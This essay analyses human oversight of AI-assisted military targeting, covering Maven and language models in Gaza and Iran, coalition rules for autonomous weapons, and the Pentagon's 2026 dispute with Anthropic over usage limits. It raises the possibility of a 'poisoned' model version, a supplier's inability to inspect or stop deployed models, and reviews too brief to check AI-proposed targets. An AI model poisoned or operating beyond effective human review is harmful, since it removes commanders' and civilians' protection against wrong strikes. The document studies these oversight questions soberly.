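The accidents give only limited support to the case for automation. The crew of the Vincennes misread good data, but the Aegis system could not tell an airliner from a fighter. If the ship had automatically fired on any approaching aircraft that ignored warnings, it would still have shot down Flight 655. It might have done so sooner, since Rogers had planned to fire at 20 nautical miles but held off because the aircraft was not emitting radar signals. A fully automatic Patriot would also have shot down the Tornado. After the Iraq war, the Defense Science Board recommended more operator oversight and control, even though it expected future attacks to be harder to defend against.

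Automatic fire is therefore easiest to justify when almost everything that fits the criteria is hostile and the supervisor has no information that the machine lacks. Both conditions can hold for fast missiles over open sea, but they did not in Kuwait in 2003, when there were more than 4,000 friendly flights for every enemy missile. They rarely hold for a list of proposed targets on land, where a reviewer can often wait for another picture and a delay usually does less harm than a wrong strike. Removing the reviewer there would let every error through, so a commander would probably do better to send the reviewer fewer proposals and allow more time for each.

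## Whether people can keep up with AI in war

In a war, reviewers can run short of time for two reasons. A weapon may have to react within seconds, as when a missile approaches a ship, or a headquarters may have hours or days but receive more proposed targets than its staff can examine. The headquarters could add reviewers or set its software to propose fewer targets, but more reviewers would not help the ship's crew. Arguments for speed often treat the headquarters' backlog as if it also required a response within seconds.

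### When a weapon has seconds

Ukraine's defence against Russian attack drones is a real case in which people have too little time to respond. A news report reproduced by The Lowdown (2026) describes an interceptor drone made by the start-up MaXon. An operator selects a target and authorises the engagement. The interceptor then flies to the attacking drone, identifies it and homes in by itself. It cannot yet launch without an operator. Another company, SkyFall, says it is testing interceptors that would launch automatically after radar detects an attack.

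Suppose radar detects 20 drones three minutes from a power station, with five pilots on duty. Each pilot can currently manage one interception at a time, so about 15 drones would get through. If each pilot could oversee four interceptors, the team might stop them all. The case for automation is strong here because the target is a machine and any delay lets it reach people. The remaining danger is that a friendly aircraft fits the system's criteria, as the British Tornado did in 2003, so commanders would have to keep their own aircraft out of the area beforehand.

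### Jammed drones in Ukraine

Even when operators have time to decide, jamming can cut them off from the drone. Ukrainian pilots increasingly rely on AI to guide drones through the last part of the flight. In Reuters' *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming* (2025), a pilot who goes by Mex described a 20-kilometre strike on what appeared to be a Russian tank and said the drone could not have hit it without this guidance. According to the military blog Trench Art, short-range drones received such guidance on a large scale in 2025 and longer-range ones in 2026.

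Ukraine's government says people must make any decision to strike. Outside analysts' descriptions of the AI-enabled drones used in the war mostly fit this position. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* explains that the drones still need an operator for tasks such as identifying a target. CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* finds that they typically do not find, select and engage targets independently.

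In practice, it is less clear whether the pilot or the software chooses the target. In The Gaze's *AI targeting systems boost accuracy of Ukrainian frontline drones*, Mex said that a pilot can set an approximate waypoint several kilometres away and let the software zero in once its camera captures the target. Unless the pilot has already seen a particular tank, for example through another drone's camera, the software may be choosing the target.

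Ukrainian manufacturers also have a practical reason to keep people involved. One developer told Air Force Times that automatic targeting finds fewer than half of the targets because the rest are camouflaged. That reason will weaken as the software improves, and only the legal and moral reasons for the policy would then remain.

### More targets than a staff can examine

Suppose four reviewers at a headquarters receive 300 proposed targets an hour. Each reviewer gets 75, which leaves 48 seconds per target. If a sound judgment takes five minutes, each reviewer can handle 12 targets an hour, and the team can handle 48. The other 252 have to wait each hour, and after an eight-hour shift the backlog is 2,016.

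The US Army has aimed for a faster pace than this. According to the head of the American geospatial intelligence agency, quoted by Breaking Defense, army leaders want units to make 1,000 "high-quality decisions" an hour about which targets to choose or dismiss. Their main tool is the Maven Smart System, made by the American company Palantir, which combines data from many sensors on one map and helps staff pair targets with weapons. According to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, about 20 people using Maven in exercises matched the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had more than 2,000 staff. If those 20 people did nothing but review targets, each would have 72 seconds per decision at 1,000 decisions an hour. The new American targeting doctrine, which reportedly lets AI start some steps itself, could increase the pace further.

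### Gaza

Former and serving Israeli officers have described very short reviews in Gaza. According to Human Rights Watch's *Questions and Answers* (2024), the army's Gospel tool (Habsora in Hebrew) reportedly generates lists of buildings to attack. Lavender reportedly rates people by their suspected links to armed groups, and "Where's Daddy?" purports to determine when a target is in a particular place.

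In April 2024 the magazine +972 published allegations about Lavender from unnamed intelligence officers. As Fortune (2024) summarised them, the system scored almost everyone in Gaza from one to 100 and at one point listed as many as 37,000 people. The officers said the army knew Lavender was only 90% accurate, but that they spent only seconds on each name, mostly confirming that the target was a man. One described spending 20 seconds on each target and being a "rubber stamp", according to The Conversation's *Israel accused of using AI to target thousands in Gaza*. Fortune could not verify the accounts.

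One person spending 20 seconds on each name could check 37,000 names in about 206 hours. At five minutes each, the check would take almost 3,100 hours. If a tenth of the names were wrong, 3,700 people would be on the list by mistake. Checking a target's sex would catch a woman who was wrongly listed, but not a man who merely shared a phone with a fighter.

The army denies the central allegations. It first said, as quoted by The Washington Times (2024), that it does not use AI to identify terrorist operatives or predict whether someone is one. A longer statement by the IDF (2024), updated in October 2026, describes Lavender as a database and Habsora as a tool that suggests which objects an analyst should research. The IDF says neither can be the sole basis for a target. Under the procedure it describes, an analyst must examine the evidence independently, an authorised intelligence officer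 must approve the target, and a commander must decide on each strike after assessing the expected harm to civilians.

These accounts conflict less than they seem to, because the army mostly describes its rules and the officers describe what they did. Three people can each approve a target without any of them looking at it for long. The army's statement doesn't include review times or how many suggestions analysts reject, though such figures would be the obvious way to rebut the allegation. The army's use of both tools to help find targets is therefore established, while the 20-second reviews remain an allegation by anonymous sources. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* suggests that any hurried reviews probably had several causes, including pressure to approve large numbers of targets, tiredness and automation bias.

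### Iran

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. American forces used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, which CSIS calls a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven. By 8 April the White House counted more than 13,000 targets, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*.

It is less certain how much of the target selection AI did. Maven and the language model Claude suggested hundreds of targets and ranked them by importance, according to Washington Post sources quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Iran war is a harbinger of future AI-powered warfare*. *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (Woodcock and Dorsey, 2026) cites reports that another language model, Grok, generated 2,000 of about 5,000 targets struck within 96 hours. Admiral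 Brad Cooper, who commanded the campaign, said that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot", according to DefenseScoop's *Centcom commander touts use of AI in fight against Iran* (2026). He added that AI could cut some processes from hours or days to seconds, but did not say how long people spent on their decisions.

A thousand strikes a day is about 42 an hour, which four reviewers could just manage at five minutes each, so the number of strikes alone does not prove that reviews were hurried. But reviewers presumably also saw targets that nobody struck, and five minutes may be far too little for a target near civilians.

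In the best-documented failure, an American missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab on the first day of the strikes, killing more than 150 people, mostly children. The intended target was a Revolutionary Guard base next door. Time pressure had little to do with the error. Satellite pictures described in CNN's reporting, as summarised for China's Xinhua news agency by 袁 (2026) in *知情人士：美袭击伊朗女校因指挥官忽视情报过时警告*, show that the base and the school shared one compound in 2013. By 2016 a fence separated them and the school had its own entrance, and in December 2025 people were visibly playing in the yard.

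Several people had a chance to stop the strike. One analyst raised concerns in 2019, but the military kept revalidating the school as a target, according to the *Letter to SecDef on Minab Strikes* (2026) from Senator Kaine's office. According to CNN's sources in Cohen's *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, the targeting databases showed warnings that the information needed updating, but senior commanders bypassed them for "expediency". Pentagon leaders were pressing for targets, so analysts updated the most threatening ones first, such as missile launchers and aircraft. Many lower-priority sites, including the school, kept their old entries.

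There is no public evidence that AI selected the school. Albergotti's sources in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (2026) say people would have chosen the base in advance and checked it again in the last day or two before the strike. Albergotti thinks AI could have prevented the attack by comparing old and new pictures. Woodcock and Dorsey argue that AI made the faulty intelligence more dangerous by turning it into operational decisions faster than people could verify it. Both claims are plausible, because software can compare pictures or speed up an attack, depending on how commanders use it. The Pentagon had not published its investigation by July, so outsiders cannot say what part Maven played in this strike.

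### What a commander can do about the backlog

The commander of the four reviewers could slow down and attack only targets that a person has properly examined. The delay matters little if the waiting targets are buildings, but if they are mobile missile launchers, many will have moved by the time a reviewer examines them.

Adding staff preserves the pace, at a price. The table gives the number of reviewers who must be at work at any moment, rounded up:

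| Proposals an hour | 20 seconds each | 5 minutes each | 30 minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 42 (the rate of strikes on the first day in Iran) | 1 | 4 | 21 |
| 300 | 2 | 25 | 150 |
| 1,000 (the US Army's goal) | 6 | 84 | 500 |

A headquarters that checks 300 proposals an hour around the clock, at five minutes each, would need 75 reviewers in three shifts. That is a lot of trained people, but far fewer than the 2,000 in the Iraq cell. An army that has saved so many posts through automation could use some of them for reviewers.

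Filtering is cheaper, but it may not save enough time. If reviewers spent 15 seconds dismissing each of 200 obvious decoys and five minutes on each of the other 100 proposals, the work would take 550 minutes, and four people have only 240 between them. The software could instead pass on only the 48 targets it ranks highest, but then nobody would see what it left out, and a wrong entry could still rank high. If the database listed the school as part of a base, a program relying on that database would have no data indicating a mistake. A better filter would block any target without a recent picture. The American databases contained warnings of this kind, but commanders could bypass them, so the filter would have to allow overrides only by a named officer and with a recorded reason.

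Approving targets in groups saves the most time. If the 300 proposals came in 30 groups of ten and each group took five minutes, the team would finish in under 40 minutes. Group approval is reasonable for ten launchers parked together in a desert but dangerous for ten houses in a city, because one house might have a family in it and the next might be empty. The Israeli army says its procedures forbid striking targets by category without assessing each one individually.

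### The case for speed

Delay can kill people when the target is about to attack. If a missile launcher needs half an hour to fire and drive away, a staff that takes two hours will strike too late to stop the missile or hit the launcher. In the early days of the war Iran launched more than 2,000 drones and 500 ballistic missiles. By 10 March its drone attacks had fallen by 83% and its missile attacks by 90%, according to the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The Washington Post's sources credited Maven and Claude with reducing Iran's ability to strike back. The attack figures do not separate the effect of AI from that of the bombing in general, and Iran may also have been saving its missiles. But even if faster targeting caused only part of the fall, it probably spared some soldiers and civilians within Iran's range.

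Speed can also leave more time for judgment. Drew Cukor, the founding director of the Pentagon programme that produced Maven, told an interviewer that analysts used to spend 97% of their time gathering data and 3% analysing it. In a ten-hour day, that leaves 18 minutes for analysis, and software that halved the gathering time would free almost five more hours for checking. Software can also process images that people would never have time to view. Maxar, a satellite company, told CSIS in 2022 that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of its images. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, similarly argues that decision-support systems can make military planning faster with fewer people while maintaining human judgment.

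Commanders could use the hours they save for closer checks or for more targets, and a goal of 1,000 decisions an hour suggests they would choose more targets.

### The case that speed is a choice

The United States chose when to start the war, and the shortage of time came largely from the order to deliver many targets by that date. The base in Minab had been there for more than a decade, and nobody has suggested that it posed an immediate threat. Commanders could therefore have left every site with outdated information off the first day's list and still attacked the launchers, without exposing their own troops to much extra danger.

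The same reasoning applies to the allegations about Gaza. The officers said most people on Lavender's list were of low importance. If so, the list was long partly because the army had decided such people were worth attacking, and few of them can have been so dangerous that a reviewer could spend no more than 20 seconds on each.

Woodcock and Dorsey argue that the friction armies want to remove gives people room to verify, doubt and assess legality. Armies are legally required to do everything feasible to verify targets, and Woodcock and Dorsey fear that armies used to very fast operations will come to regard less and less checking as feasible. This is a serious worry, because commanders should not be able to excuse inadequate checking by pointing to a shortage of time they created.

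Supporters of speed can reply that fixed targets are sometimes urgent too. A command post may be empty an hour after the war begins, and hitting many sites at once can keep the enemy from dispersing. These are reasons to strike some buildings quickly, but they do not explain why a low-priority base had to be struck quickly too.

The hardest cases involve soldiers in danger. In 2019, while American special forces were raiding the Islamic State leader's compound in Barisha, Syria, Maven detected a vehicle that people had missed. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) recounts that the ground commander called in an attack. The attack killed two men and maimed a third, who said they were farm workers driving home. The US military rejected the claim of civilian harm. With troops 300 metres away, the commander could not have waited two hours, but Maven's detection of the vehicle gave no information about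 who was in it.

### Evidence that would settle the argument

Shabibi also examined early American use of AI in Somalia and found no evidence that it had reduced civilian harm. The United States does not disclose which strikes Maven supported, so such studies can only compare the periods before and after its introduction. Much else may have changed between those periods.

Armed forces could do better with records they probably already have, which would show how long each reviewer had a proposal open, how many proposals people rejected, and how old the newest picture was. Auditors could then give a sample of approved targets to new analysts with no deadline. Suppose that, out of 1,000 targets, the slower review would have caught 20 wrong ones but let 30 launchers escape. The auditors could estimate how many people would have died from each kind of mistake. They would need to count mobile and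 fixed targets separately, because speed might save lives when the target is a launcher but lead to more deaths when it is a building, and a combined average would hide both effects.

If slower reviews of fixed targets rejected hardly any more targets than fast reviews, the critics' case would be much weaker. But if slower reviews caught many more errors and few targets escaped in the meantime, urgency would not justify fast reviews of fixed targets.

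The most obvious place to start is the inquiry into the Minab strike, in which investigators have interviewed service members involved in the strike. But according to Cohen's sources, Central Command has restricted the details to a handful of officers, even though commanders still striking Iran could have used them to avoid similar mistakes.

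## Whose rules apply when allies share one targeting system

NATO plans to link its members' sensors and weapons along the border with Russia. In C4ISRNET's *NATO eastern deterrence strategy takes shape around autonomous zone* (2026), Brigadier General Chris Gent of NATO's land command says that sensors should be able to "trigger each other's effectors across international boundaries". Effectors are weapons and other devices that act on a target. Gent says one remaining obstacle is that countries differ on when an autonomous sensor may fire them. Coalitions have fought under differing rules for decades, but their methods for handling those differences only work if someone has time to object.

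### How allies refused targets over Libya

Goddard (2017), in *Understanding the Challenge of Legal Interoperability in Coalition Operations*, describes two basic ways to handle differing rules. All members can follow the strictest member's rules, which is simple but stops some countries from taking actions they consider lawful. Alternatively, each can follow its own, which leaves the commander to keep track of what every contingent may do.

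NATO members agree on a plan and common rules of engagement, then declare national caveats for their own forces. Coalition staffs often record each country's position in a matrix. But two countries may both agree to attack members of an armed group while requiring different degrees of certainty about who belongs to it, and this difference might not appear in the common rules or the caveats.

Caveats rule out certain kinds of mission in advance. A country can also refuse a particular strike through a "red card holder", a national officer who can withhold its forces.

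NATO used this system in Libya in 2011, when it led an air campaign under a UN mandate to protect civilians. According to NATO (2011), a Canadian general commanded the operation, and an air operations centre in Poggio Renatico, Italy, controlled it in real time. Norway sent fighter jets and placed a red card holder and a military lawyer at the centre. An official inquiry published by the Norwegian government found that the red card holder could hold back or abort any Norwegian mission and had to call the national headquarters when in doubt.

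The red card holder checked each target against humanitarian law, the UN mandate, the rules of engagement and the commander's intent. The officer also reviewed the intelligence, the choice of weapon and any national restrictions. One national restriction was not to take part in attacks aimed directly at Muammar Gaddafi and Libya's political leadership.

In one case, NATO assigned Norwegian jets a target that its files described as an electricity mast. Norwegian intelligence staff noticed that the pictures did not match the description. Analysts studied the video and concluded that the buildings were probably religious. The red card holder and the lawyer raised this with the NATO staff responsible, who reassessed the target as a mosque and removed it from the list.

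The pilots could also refuse to strike. Norwegian pilots were supposed to make their own final check if conditions allowed. Olimpieri and Nicolson describe in *Sirte, Destructions* how two Canadian jets sent to attack a Libyan airfield in March 2011 turned back because the pilots saw unknown buildings near the target.

A red card lets a country refuse targets but not choose them. Science Norway's *Norwegian Air Force left decisions to others in Libya* reports that Norway dropped nearly 600 bombs but had little say in where they fell. The inquiry largely agrees about the choice of targets but found that Norwegians had real influence over the missions their own jets flew. The mosque example supports the inquiry's finding.

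### Why a red card needs time

Several people in different places took part in the check on the mosque, which was possible because the jets had not yet attacked. Norway's system was weaker when time was short. In practice, only one general at the national headquarters could settle urgent questions, and the Norwegian government's inquiry considered this a vulnerability. Officers who could not resolve a doubt were supposed to err on the side of refusing.

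In *Redesigning NATO's Targeting Enterprise for Peer Conflict*, Hart (2025) recalls that NATO struggled to handle 20 to 30 targets a day in Libya, or one every 48 to 72 minutes. Hart, a retired British air vice-marshal, expects a major war to require hundreds a day, and at 300 a new one would arrive about every five minutes. He wants governments to delegate authority in advance and to accept that some attacks will have no direct human involvement. He now advises Oracle, which sells cloud computing that his redesigned system would need in large amounts. Even so, that rate of targets would be a problem for anyone who wants to keep red cards, the national vetoes over strikes.

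More red card holders would help with a long list of targets, but nobody would consult them if a sensor fired a weapon automatically. The problem also affects decisions made above the operations room. Hill, NATO's legal adviser until 2020, warned that year in *AI's Impact on Multilateral Military Cooperation* that allies might see AI-driven speed as a way around consensus and the political control of the North Atlantic Council, NATO's main decision-making body.

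Slow and cautious procedures can also lead to civilian deaths. During the Libyan campaign, staff watched live pictures of a military vehicle firing missiles into residential areas of Misrata. The vehicle was parked beside a civilian building, apparently a warehouse, and nobody saw any civilians nearby. Its missiles were hitting homes, but the warehouse shielded it from attack because NATO's method for estimating collateral damage often did not distinguish between types of civilian building.

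### Legal differences between the allies

The United States and Turkey are not parties to Additional Protocol I, but much of the law in such treaties also binds non-members as customary law, which comes from the general practice of states. Goddard argues that differences in interpretation probably cause more trouble than differences in treaty membership.

The United States counts objects that sustain an enemy's war effort, including some economic ones, as military targets. Many allies reject this. An American targeting program might flag an oil terminal whose exports pay for the war, while a European ally would consider the same terminal civilian. Allies that agree on a rule can also apply it differently, since two officers may disagree about how much civilian harm is proportionate.

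NATO's European members have joined the European Convention on Human Rights, but the United States and Canada have not. The European Court of Human Rights can issue binding judgments against the convention's members, while the UN committee that oversees the main global treaty on civil and political rights has no such power. An American and a Dutch officer might therefore understand the right to life in the same way but expose their governments to different legal risks. How far these treaties apply to operations abroad is disputed, and the United States maintains that the global treaty does not bind it outside its own territory.

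Putting troops under a foreign commander does not usually remove their government's responsibility. In *Jaloud v. Netherlands* (2014), the European Court of Human Rights held the Netherlands responsible for the conduct of Dutch troops in Iraq, although they were under the operational control of a British headquarters. The Dutch government had kept full command and set its own rules on the use of force. In an earlier case about Kosovo, the court had attributed the conduct of a NATO-led force to the UN alone, but Goddard advises governments not to count on the same result again.

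In 2013, the Dutch Supreme Court held the Netherlands responsible for its peacekeepers' eviction of people from their compound when Srebrenica fell, partly because the government could have prevented the evictions if it had known about them in time. This reasoning is hard to apply to a weapon that attacks within seconds, since no government could learn of the attack in time to stop it. Responsibility should instead rest on the government's decision to connect the weapon to the network, which it did control. Otherwise, a state could argue that it had no control over the attack, and could reduce its responsibility by making its weapons faster.

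### When one ally's sensor cues another's weapon

A country that supplies target data may have to answer for what another country does with it. The articles on state responsibility drafted by the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, are influential but not binding. Under Article 16, a state is responsible if it helps another commit an unlawful act. The help must be significant but need not be essential, and supplying a target's location would normally qualify.

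Article 16 applies only if the helping state knows the circumstances of the unlawful act, and the commission's commentary even requires an intention to facilitate it. A government that avoids asking what its partner does with the data could arguably escape responsibility. The act must also be unlawful for both states. If only one ally's policy requires a person to approve every attack, an attack by the other without such approval does not become unlawful under international law just because the first ally would have forbidden it.

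These limits protect an ally that only assists. Allies that carry out an unlawful attack together are each responsible for it, and an automatic link makes it harder to tell assistance from joint action. If a Dutch analyst sends coordinates to an American officer, who decides whether to fire, the Netherlands is probably assisting. If a signal from a Dutch radar launches an American missile without anyone making that decision, the radar is arguably part of the attack. A cautious government might therefore attach a caveat to its data as well as to its weapons.

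### Three allies and a target exposed for 20 seconds

Oktenli imagines three allies on one network. Ally A requires a person to authorise each attack. Ally B permits autonomous attacks inside a pre-approved area. Ally C treats the same action as routine self-defence that needs no specific authorisation.

Suppose A's drone sees an enemy rocket launcher leave a shed to fire at allied troops. The launcher will be back under cover in 20 seconds. One of B's loitering munitions is overhead and needs 10 seconds to dive. An officer from C commands the operation. A's approval takes 40 seconds.

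Under the strictest rule, the munition cannot strike until A approves. By the time it could hit the shed's forecourt, after 50 seconds, the launcher has been gone for 30 seconds. The troops remain in danger, and although nobody has to answer for an unlawful attack, A's government may have to explain the losses to its allies. Requiring approval effectively bans attacks on targets exposed this briefly, because the decision would always come too late for A's officer to exercise any judgment.

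Under the weapon owner's rule, the munition hits the launcher after ten seconds, provided the shed is inside B's approved area. If the shed is just outside, the launcher escapes. B is responsible for the attack because its forces carried it out. A may discover afterwards that its drone started an attack its own forces could not have made. A could also share responsibility if the attack was unlawful.

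Under the commander's rule, the munition attacks after ten seconds wherever the shed is. This has the smallest military disadvantage but complicates responsibility. As Goddard explains, a state stays responsible for its forces even when they exceed its instructions, so B would be responsible for an attack it had forbidden. C might also be responsible, because the attack followed orders from C's officer. Calling the attack self-defence would not make it lawful to hit a civilian vehicle, and the Patriot crew that shot down a British Tornado in 2003 also believed it was defending itself.

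| Rule | Earliest impact | Result | Who answers if the attack is unlawful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strictest | 50 seconds | Launcher escapes | No attack takes place |
| Weapon owner's | 10 seconds, inside B's area only | Launcher destroyed inside the area, escapes outside it | B, and possibly A |
| Commander's | 10 seconds, anywhere | Launcher destroyed | B, probably C, and possibly A |

Now suppose the drone reports ten such launchers in a day, but one is really a lorry carrying pipes. Eight of the ten vehicles, including the lorry, are in B's area. The strictest rule spares the lorry but lets all nine launchers escape. The weapon owner's rule destroys seven launchers and the lorry, and the commander's rule destroys all nine and the lorry. The choice depends heavily on how often the system is wrong and how many people each surviving launcher would kill.

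Oktenli identifies three parties who could be held responsible for a strike: the state whose platform carried it out, the state whose sensors cued it, and the commander whose network settings fixed the threshold. Nobody has decided in advance which of them should be responsible. JAPCC's *Autonomous Collaborative Platforms* (2026), a paper by a military research centre in Germany, foresees similar questions about autonomous aircraft that allies develop and use together. It calls for clearly defined authorities for machine-led operations.

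Ally B, which owns the weapon, should probably bear the main responsibility. It has reviewed the weapon's legality and set its limits, it can withdraw the weapon, and red cards already give it a veto. But B cannot check everything A's drone reports, so A should still answer for the quality of its data, and C for changing the settings.

### Oktenli's proposal

Oktenli, an independent researcher in Washington, wants allies to settle such disagreements before they use a shared system. Each state would declare its authorisation threshold in machine-readable form. The system would apply the most restrictive declared threshold by default and log which threshold it applied at the moment of action. Allies would also rehearse disagreements about thresholds in their exercises.

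This is partly a digital version of the matrix that coalition staffs already use. In the three-ally case, the officer from C would learn while planning the operation that no munition could attack a briefly exposed launcher based on data from A's drone. The officer could then move the troops out of range or ask B to send its own drone. The disagreement would remain, but the commander would have hours to work around it instead of 20 seconds.

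Geopolitical Monitor's *A Question no Data Standard can Answer* describes a similar scheme in more detail, mainly for coalitions in Asia and the Pacific. Each country would register a profile of what its systems may do, and software would calculate the most permissive level that every country could accept. It would recalculate this level when a country joined or left, or when a patrol turned into a war. Countries would also sign attack orders with cryptographic keys. One signature could be enough to intercept an incoming missile, while approved types of target could require a majority and any others unanimity.

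Both schemes are still proposals. *Autonomous Systems, National ROE, and Legal Frameworks in Coalition Mosaic Warfare*, a research topic from the US Air Force's Air University, calls for new ways to coordinate national rules of engagement without slowing forces down, so the question is evidently still open.

### Would the most cautious ally have a veto?

Applying the strictest ally's rules by default would give that ally a veto over any attack that used its equipment, and the launcher example shows how much the alliance could lose as a result. Supporters can reply that no ally would have to do what its own rules forbid, and that national caveats already restrict NATO commanders. But a caveat normally restricts only the forces of the country that declares it. If country A's threshold governed every weapon on the network, A would also restrict country B's munitions, even when B relied on its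 own sensors. Limiting the default to attacks in which A takes part would be fairer, although commanders might then stop using A's drones and lose the information they provide.

An exception for defence would solve part of the problem. Hardly anyone would want three governments to vote on whether to intercept a missile already in flight. An attack on the launcher is a harder case, because C considers it defensive and A does not. With such an exception, allies would argue about what counts as self-defence instead, so they would need to agree on a definition, with examples, before an operation.

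It can also be unclear which threshold is strictest. Country A is stricter inside the approved area, because it requires a person's approval. Country B is stricter outside it, because it forbids autonomous attacks there, while A would allow an attack that a person had approved. The software would have to combine both countries' conditions instead of choosing one threshold, and the combined conditions of a dozen allies might permit very little.

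### Secret rules and an enemy that learns them

Governments keep many rules of engagement secret, sometimes even from allies. Geopolitical Monitor's scheme would protect the logs with hashes, short codes calculated from a record. An ally could publish the hash and keep the record secret, and any later change to the record would be detectable. Hashing works for logs but not for thresholds, because the shared software needs the actual threshold to apply it. Allies could keep the thresholds on a classified network and have the software return only yes or no, but a partner that saw enough results could work out much of the rule.

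In Global Security Review's *Allied Autonomy Is Creating a New Seam in Extended Deterrence* (2026), Oktenli warns that adversaries could learn the allies' rules from their responses and design provocations that one country's machines would respond to and another's would not. Russian drones have already tested several countries' responses, and Gent told C4ISRNET that such incursions force allies to decide whether to shoot and to consider where the drone might land.

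Oktenli's remedy in that article includes publishing national authority profiles, which seems to give the enemy some help. Broad principles could be public, but a 40-second approval time should not be, because an enemy that knew the figure would keep its launchers in the open for only 20 seconds.

Jamming is an even easier way to exploit a strict default. Under Geopolitical Monitor's scheme, the coalition has less authority to act when it cannot reach a member to confirm an action. This protects civilians from a weapon acting on old permissions, but it also lets an enemy stop attacks by cutting the link to the most cautious ally. The scheme is sensible for a peacetime patrol, but for an invasion, allies would need to agree beforehand on what each weapon may still do alone, and for how long.

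Without a common default, the enemy could still exploit the differences between national rules, and the allies might not notice those differences until a machine had fired. The need for secrecy is therefore better met by protecting the declarations than by not making any.

### Rules that cannot be coded

Software can easily check whether a vehicle is inside an area or an officer has approved an attack. It is much harder to code a test for whether a strike serves the commander's intent or the expected civilian harm is excessive. The warehouse in Misrata shows the risk of a method that treats different buildings alike, even when people apply it.

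Oktenli can fairly reply that the proposal requires machines to read who may authorise an attack, not to judge whether it is lawful. But if a country declared that a person must assess proportionality whenever a building is within 100 metres, the software would have to detect the building and describe it correctly. If the database listed a mosque as an electricity mast, the system could apply every ally's threshold correctly and still attack the mosque. Norway's analysts caught that mistake by comparing the pictures with the description, and that check would still be necessary if allies declared their thresholds.

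### Logs and rehearsals

A log could help investigators establish whose rule a system had followed, but it would not make a government publish the answer. According to ICTJ, a transitional justice organisation, Denmark's defence ministry promised a review after evidence emerged that its aircraft had taken part in strikes that killed 14 civilians in Libya. Denmark was the first of the ten countries in the bombing campaign to acknowledge a possible link to civilian deaths. An adviser to the UN inquiry on Libya complained that NATO had refused to answer questions about civilian casualties at the time. For a log to be useful, an investigator would therefore need the right to read it, including the parts that a government would prefer to keep secret.

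A state's responsibility for assistance depends on what it knew, so a government might prefer not to receive logs of its partners' attacks. Allies could prevent governments from refusing them by making the exchange of logs a condition of joining the network.

Rehearsals are the easiest part of the proposal to adopt, because they do not require allies to accept the strictest rule or publish anything. Allied Command Transformation, which is responsible for modernising NATO's forces, already uses the alliance's version of the Maven system to help build exercises. Its staff could add the launcher, the lorry and the three conflicting rules to one of these exercises. A's officers would have to approve an attack within ten seconds for the munition to arrive in time. The exercise would show whether they could do that and still notice the pipes.

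## Who sets the limits when private companies supply the AI

Allies can agree on when an officer must approve an attack and still depend on a private company for the software that presents the target to that officer. The company may have its own views on what the software should be used for. In 2026, a disagreement of this kind between the Pentagon and one of its main AI suppliers went to court.

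### What a supplier controls

Suppose a European army headquarters uses an American company's language model to read drone reports and propose targets. The company writes the usage terms, which might forbid putting the model in an autonomous weapon even if the army's lawyers consider that lawful. This raises the question of whether an unelected company should have that authority. The company may also struggle to enforce its terms, because it may be unable to see how soldiers use the model on a classified network.

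The company also trains the model and decides when to replace it. Suppose four reviewers check 40 proposed targets an hour, which gives them six minutes for each. If a new version is better at spotting vehicles and proposes 120 an hour, the reviewers have only two minutes for each, even though the army's rules haven't changed.

The company also largely decides what the army can inspect. It may keep its training data, test results and list of known failures secret. An officer who doesn't know that the model often mistakes fuel lorries for missile launchers has no particular reason to double-check a target it labels as a launcher.

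Whether the company can withdraw its service depends on where the model runs. It could cut off access to a model on its own servers within minutes, but a copy on the army's computers would keep working, though the company would not replace it with newer versions. Suddenly losing the model could harm oversight as well as fighting power if the headquarters had already dismissed the analysts who used to do the work by hand.

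### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The American company Anthropic develops the language model Claude. Most of the facts in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) are undisputed. American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The terms for military users were looser than the commercial ones and allowed, for example, offensive cyber operations. They always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and "lethal autonomous warfare".

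In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept those two. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every Pentagon contract for AI services.

Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February and gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it did not, the Pentagon would label Anthropic a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the restrictions. The judge later pointed out that the first threat implied the company was a danger to national security, while the second implied that it was essential to it. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February.

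The next day President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and gave the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced the supply-chain label and barred any company that does business with the military from doing any business with Anthropic. Its rival OpenAI announced a Pentagon deal around the same time. In a leaked internal memo, Amodei called the "safety layer" reportedly included in that deal "safety theater".

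The war with Iran began on 28 February, the day after the US government told its forces to give up Claude. They reportedly still used it to help suggest targets. Negotiations had not quite ended. On 4 March, a day after Hegseth signed the formal designation, Emil Michael, the under secretary handling the talks, wrote to Amodei that "we are very close here".

### Two courts, two answers

The Pentagon had relied on two laws on supply-chain risk, so Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March. A federal judge in California suspended the measures on 26 March. She ruled on 27 August that the government had illegally punished Anthropic for criticising it in public, and that the law in question was aimed at covert sabotage, not at a supplier that openly refuses contract terms.

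She also wrote in her order that Anthropic cannot see the Pentagon's prompts, and cannot alter or shut down a model the Pentagon is already using. The Pentagon and outside cloud providers test each new version before anyone uses it in operations. Michael had warned that Anthropic might switch Claude off during an operation, but the government later dropped that claim and argued that a future version might be "poisoned". The judge found no basis for suspecting that Anthropic would do this.

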